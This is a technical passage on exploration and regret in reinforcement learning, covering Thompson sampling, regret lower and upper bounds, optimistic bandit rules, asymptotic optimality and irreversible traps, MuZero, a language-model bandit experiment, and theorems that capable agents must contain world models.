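In the lever problem, the agent needs only two policies, "always risky" for θ = 0.8 and "always safe" for θ = 0.2. For ten pulls, backward induction on the mixture would have to solve 349,525 decisions if it treated every history separately. Counting payoffs and misses greatly shortens that calculation, but few problems have histories that can be summarized so briefly.

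Thompson sampling earns less on average than the Bayes-optimal policy here. On the first pull, the agent chooses each lever with probability 0.5. If it pulls the safe lever, it learns nothing and averages 0.55 + 0.525 = 1.075 payoffs over the two pulls. If it pulls the risky lever, it draws θ = 0.8 for the second pull with probability 0.8 after a payoff and 0.2 after a miss, and averages 0.5 + 0.579 = 1.079. Overall it averages 1.077, compared with 1.115 for the Bayes-optimal policy. Pulling the safe lever twice would average 1.10, so with only two pulls Thompson sampling does worse than not exploring.

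The method also requires care in updating beliefs. The agent's actions now depend on a random draw of θ, which makes them look like evidence about θ. In the combined model, θ = 0.8 always goes with pulling the risky lever and θ = 0.2 never does. If the agent pulled that lever and conditioned on having done so, the probability of θ = 0.8 would become

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1,

and the agent would be certain that the lever is good before seeing whether it pays. But the draw took place inside the agent and has no connection with the real lever. Ortega and Braun therefore treat past actions as interventions, in the sense of Judea Pearl's causal calculus. An action that the agent itself has set gets probability 1 under every candidate, so only the observations change the beliefs.

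An intervention can still make the next observation more informative. Ortega and Braun describe a device with a green and a red light, one of which influences the other, but the agent doesn't know which. Each light is on half the time, and the two match with probability 3/4. The agent can't learn which light is the cause just by seeing both on. But if the agent turns on the green light itself, the red light will be on with probability 3/4 if green influences red, and 1/2 if it doesn't. Seeing red on then raises the probability that green influences red from 1/2 to 3/5.

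Ortega and Braun regard Thompson sampling as a principled way to handle uncertainty about which policy is best, not just a heuristic. On average, though, it does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy for the same prior, sometimes by a wide margin. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with n + 1 levers. The first always pays 1 − ε, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and 100 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 1 in total compared with always pulling the best lever. An agent using Thompson sampling tries one unknown lever after another until it finds the best, and loses about 50.

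Over a long interaction, Thompson sampling has an advantage of its own. Suppose the two-lever problem goes on forever with a discount of 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the risky lever until misses outnumber payoffs, then pulls the safe lever forever. Let x be the probability that this ever happens when θ = 0.8. Either the first pull misses, or it pays and the misses then have to catch up by two, so

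x = 0.2 + 0.8x².

The relevant solution is x = 1/4, so a quarter of the time the agent gives up the better lever for good and loses 0.25 in expected payoff on every later pull. The agent accepts this risk because it discounts later payoffs, which keeps its expected discounted regret to about 0.53 out of the 8 that an informed agent would get. Thompson sampling never gives up the better lever for good, because the probability it assigns to θ = 0.8 never reaches zero. When misses outnumber hits by one, it still pulls the risky lever with probability 1/5.

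### How fast must regret grow?

A multi-armed bandit is a set of levers, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a policy's regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of pulls T, provided it grows more slowly than any positive power of T for every possible set of payoff probabilities. The condition excludes policies such as always pulling the same lever, which has no regret if that lever happens to be the best.

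Let p* be the payoff probability of the best lever and p that of a worse one. For large T, each worse lever adds at least about

ln T × (p* − p) / d(p, p*)

to the regret, where d(p, p*) = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)) is the relative entropy between the levers' payoffs. If the designer knows neither lever's probability and the true values are 0.55 and 0.8, this comes to about 1.57 ln T. The agent then loses roughly 11 payoffs in a thousand pulls and 22 in a million.

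The logarithm arises because the agent has to rule out the possibility that the worse lever really pays slightly more than 0.8 and has just been unlucky. After n pulls, the probability of such bad luck is roughly exp(−n × d). To bring it down to about 1/T, the agent needs about (ln T)/d pulls of the worse lever, each of which loses p* − p on average. If θ = 0.8 and the designer knows that the safe lever pays with probability 0.55, the loss no longer grows with ln T, because the lever that needs testing is also the better one.

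This bound applies when the payoff probabilities stay fixed as T grows. If an adversary can choose the probabilities after learning T, regret is at least of order √(KT), as Leike and colleagues note. With two levers, the adversary makes the gap between them about 1/√T. Detecting a gap that small takes about T pulls, and each mistaken pull loses about 1/√T, so the total loss is about √T.

Markov decision processes are harder because the agent may have to travel to a state before it can test an action there. Suppose there are S observed states and A actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get between the hardest pair of states. The worst-case lower bound on regret after T steps is of order √(DSAT). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a 2009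 algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues with an upper bound of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

With 100 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the lower bound is about 100,000 and the old upper bound about 4.5 million, leaving out constants. An agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step, or a million in total, so the old upper bound is no use to the designer. In 2024 Victor Boone and Zihan Zhang closed the gap with an efficient algorithm whose regret is at most of order √(BSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. B is the most that the starting state can change an optimal agent's total reward in the long run, and it never exceeds the diameter D. In the worst case, only constants and logarithmic factors can still be improved.

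A similar result holds if the environment restarts after every T steps. Zihan Zhang, Yuxin Chen, Jason Lee and Simon Du showed in 2023 that an agent can keep its regret over N such episodes to the order of √(T³SAN) or the trivial limit TN, whichever is smaller. This bound also matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, even if the law differs from one step of an episode to the next.

### Optimism

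Many algorithms with good regret bounds use optimism: they act on the most favourable view of the environment that the data still make plausible. In a bandit, a common rule scores each lever by

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls and n the number of pulls of that lever. The agent pulls the lever with the highest score. Suppose neither probability is known, and after 100 pulls the safe lever has paid 44 times out of 80 and the risky one 9 times out of 20. The scores are

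Safe lever: 0.55 + √(9.21/80) = 0.89

Risky lever: 0.45 + √(9.21/20) = 1.13

The agent pulls the risky lever, despite its lower average, because an average from 20 pulls is much less certain than one from 80. If the risky lever's average stays at 0.45, its score falls below the safe lever's after about 30 more pulls. The safe lever's score then falls as the agent pulls it, and the agent goes back to the risky one at longer and longer intervals.

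An optimistic agent acts on a favourable view of its environment, and either does well or discovers that the view is wrong. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use optimism to build agents for very general classes of environments. They point out that a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even when it considers only finitely many candidate environments, all deterministic and all with positive prior probability.

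### Mistakes that can't be undone

The bounds above assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent first chooses between two doors. Every later reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. The agent cannot go back, and nothing distinguishes the doors in advance. For any policy, there is an arrangement of the doors in which it chooses the wrong one with probability at least 1/2. Its expected regret in that arrangement is at least 1/2 per step, and learning cannot reduce it.

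Theorists therefore often use a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest expected discounted reward attainable after history hₜ, and V^π(hₜ) the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy π, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) goes to zero in every environment of a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time goes to zero in every such environment. An agent behind the wrong door meets both standards, because no other policy would earn more from there.

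Even so, the standards are hard to meet. For the class of all deterministic environments that a computer can simulate, Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results about deterministic policies:

- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discounts are computable.
- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

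The proof of the first result starts with an environment where "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later "down". The policy never makes a run that long, so it keeps earning at most 1/2 when it could earn at least 3/4. For the second result, the environment simulates the agent's program and rewards whichever action the program doesn't choose. For the third, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, and finding a hidden reward may require exploring for as long as it has already lived.

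With a fixed discount γ, a weakly optimal policy exists. It acts as if the true environment were the first one on a list to fit everything observed so far. At step k it also starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of random exploration lasting about ln k steps. The bursts become rarer but never stop, and they eventually become long enough to uncover any error that matters. No program can carry out this policy, because finding the first environment that fits is not computable.

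A policy that randomises can avoid the first negative result. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), the agent explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This probability goes to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn under the agent's prior, but the agent still explores enough to predict the results of any course of action. It is strongly optimal in every computable environment, random or deterministic, as long as it doesn't become ever more far-sighted.

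Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in a third sense: the expected value of V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) goes to zero. In general, this neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it. Their agent keeps each sampled environment for many steps, until nearly all the discounted weight has passed, so it has time to carry out a plan. It isn't strongly optimal, because in some environments it keeps starting explorations that turn out badly, though less and less often.

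This result also has a consequence for ordinary regret. An environment is recoverable if the loss from following the worst policy for t steps before switching to the best one, rather than following the best one all along, shrinks to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment with suitable discounts, Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate. Even for Markov decision processes in which every state remains reachable, it requires a horizon that grows, but slowly. With a fixed discount, the horizon doesn't grow, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery.

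Pursuing asymptotic optimality can even be dangerous, since an agent has to enter traps to find out whether they contain something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, every event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to almost maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

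Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. This description suits a person or an autopilot, but they concede it doesn't suit a chess program. As an alternative, they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero, but it gives up the guarantee of reaching the optimum.

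### Experiments with learned models

DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero allow a comparison between planning in a known environment and planning with a learned model. AlphaZero, from 2017, had the rules of chess, shogi and Go built in and used them to work out the position after each move it considered. MuZero, from 2019, searched with a neural network trained to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions. It received the legal moves in the actual position but had no rules to apply inside its search. Both programs simulated 800 continuations per move. After training, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

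The MuZero experiment shows that a learned model can be as useful for planning as the exact rules, but it doesn't measure regret. MuZero played millions of training games in which losing did no harm, and nobody knows the optimal policy for Go, chess or shogi. The rules of these games are also deterministic, and no mistake has effects beyond the end of a game.

Bandits allow a direct comparison with the known-environment optimum, which is to pull the best lever every time. In a 2025 experiment, Thomas Schmied and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 27B language model play 64 bandits for 50 pulls each. The model had to write out an optimistic scoring rule like the one above, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the lever with the highest score 87% of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose that lever on only 21% of pulls, and on 58% it chose the best-scoring lever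 among those it had already tried. Further training with rewards increased exploration and lowered regret. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about those models. But they show that an agent can have regret even when it doesn't lack information, because it fails to act on what it has worked out.

### Must a capable agent have a model?

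MuZero learned a model because its designers built it to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned one, whatever its design. They assume:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many observed states, at least two actions, an unchanging law, and a way to get from any state to any other.
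- The agent follows a deterministic policy that depends on the goal it is given. Goals consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

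√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the action will be tried 100 times, and the agent's first move commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. If P = 0.8, an optimal agent bets on more than k when k is well below 80 and on at most k when k is well above 80. The value of k at which it switches reveals P. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its first move can therefore reconstruct the law without looking inside the agent.

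An agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal almost nothing about its environment. If it has one pull and chooses the risky lever, we learn only that this lever pays out at least as often as the other. Richens and colleagues prove that, for such agents, no procedure can place any useful limit on the transition probabilities.

They also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. These agents learned from records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

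Savage's axioms let an observer assign beliefs to an agent whose choices are consistent, but those beliefs may be false. In this theorem, the agent's success ties the recovered model to the actual law. An agent with low regret for many deep goals must come close to knowing its environment in Ortega's sense, including what would follow from actions it seldom takes. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Low regret for a single goal requires much less knowledge. If θ = 0.2, an agent that always pulls the safe lever has no regret, even if it knows nothing about what the risky lever does.

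*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) is one of several replies that change the assumptions. It allows randomised policies and requires low regret only on average over the bets. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most a term that shrinks as 1/√n plus a term proportional to the average regret. Nayebi also shows that even a perfect transition model isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the other lever would have paid out on the same pull.

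The two papers that extend the theorem to hidden states seem to disagree. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the law governing the hidden states can still be recovered. Nayebi holds that it can't without further assumptions, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. According to Nayebi, low regret only requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. The results differ because the goals in Cifuentes's proof refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes concedes that if goals refer only to observations, the agent needn't know the hidden law. Cifuentes's proof also relies on an agent that has unlimited time and can do no better than move at random after placing its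 first bet.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the demand for competence at every goal. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1 that the designer allows, every such policy that isn't optimal exceeds that rate at some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes n and whose proof uses only n particular goals, but it counts against assuming that a real agent's failure rate stays constant as goals become deeper.

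Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.026, less than half the earlier one. However, 0.02 of this comes from the failure rate and doesn't shrink as n grows. Their procedure also requires the true value of P as an input, to check that the agent's bets are consistent with it, so a designer can use it to certify that an agent knows part of an environment only if the designer already knows that part.
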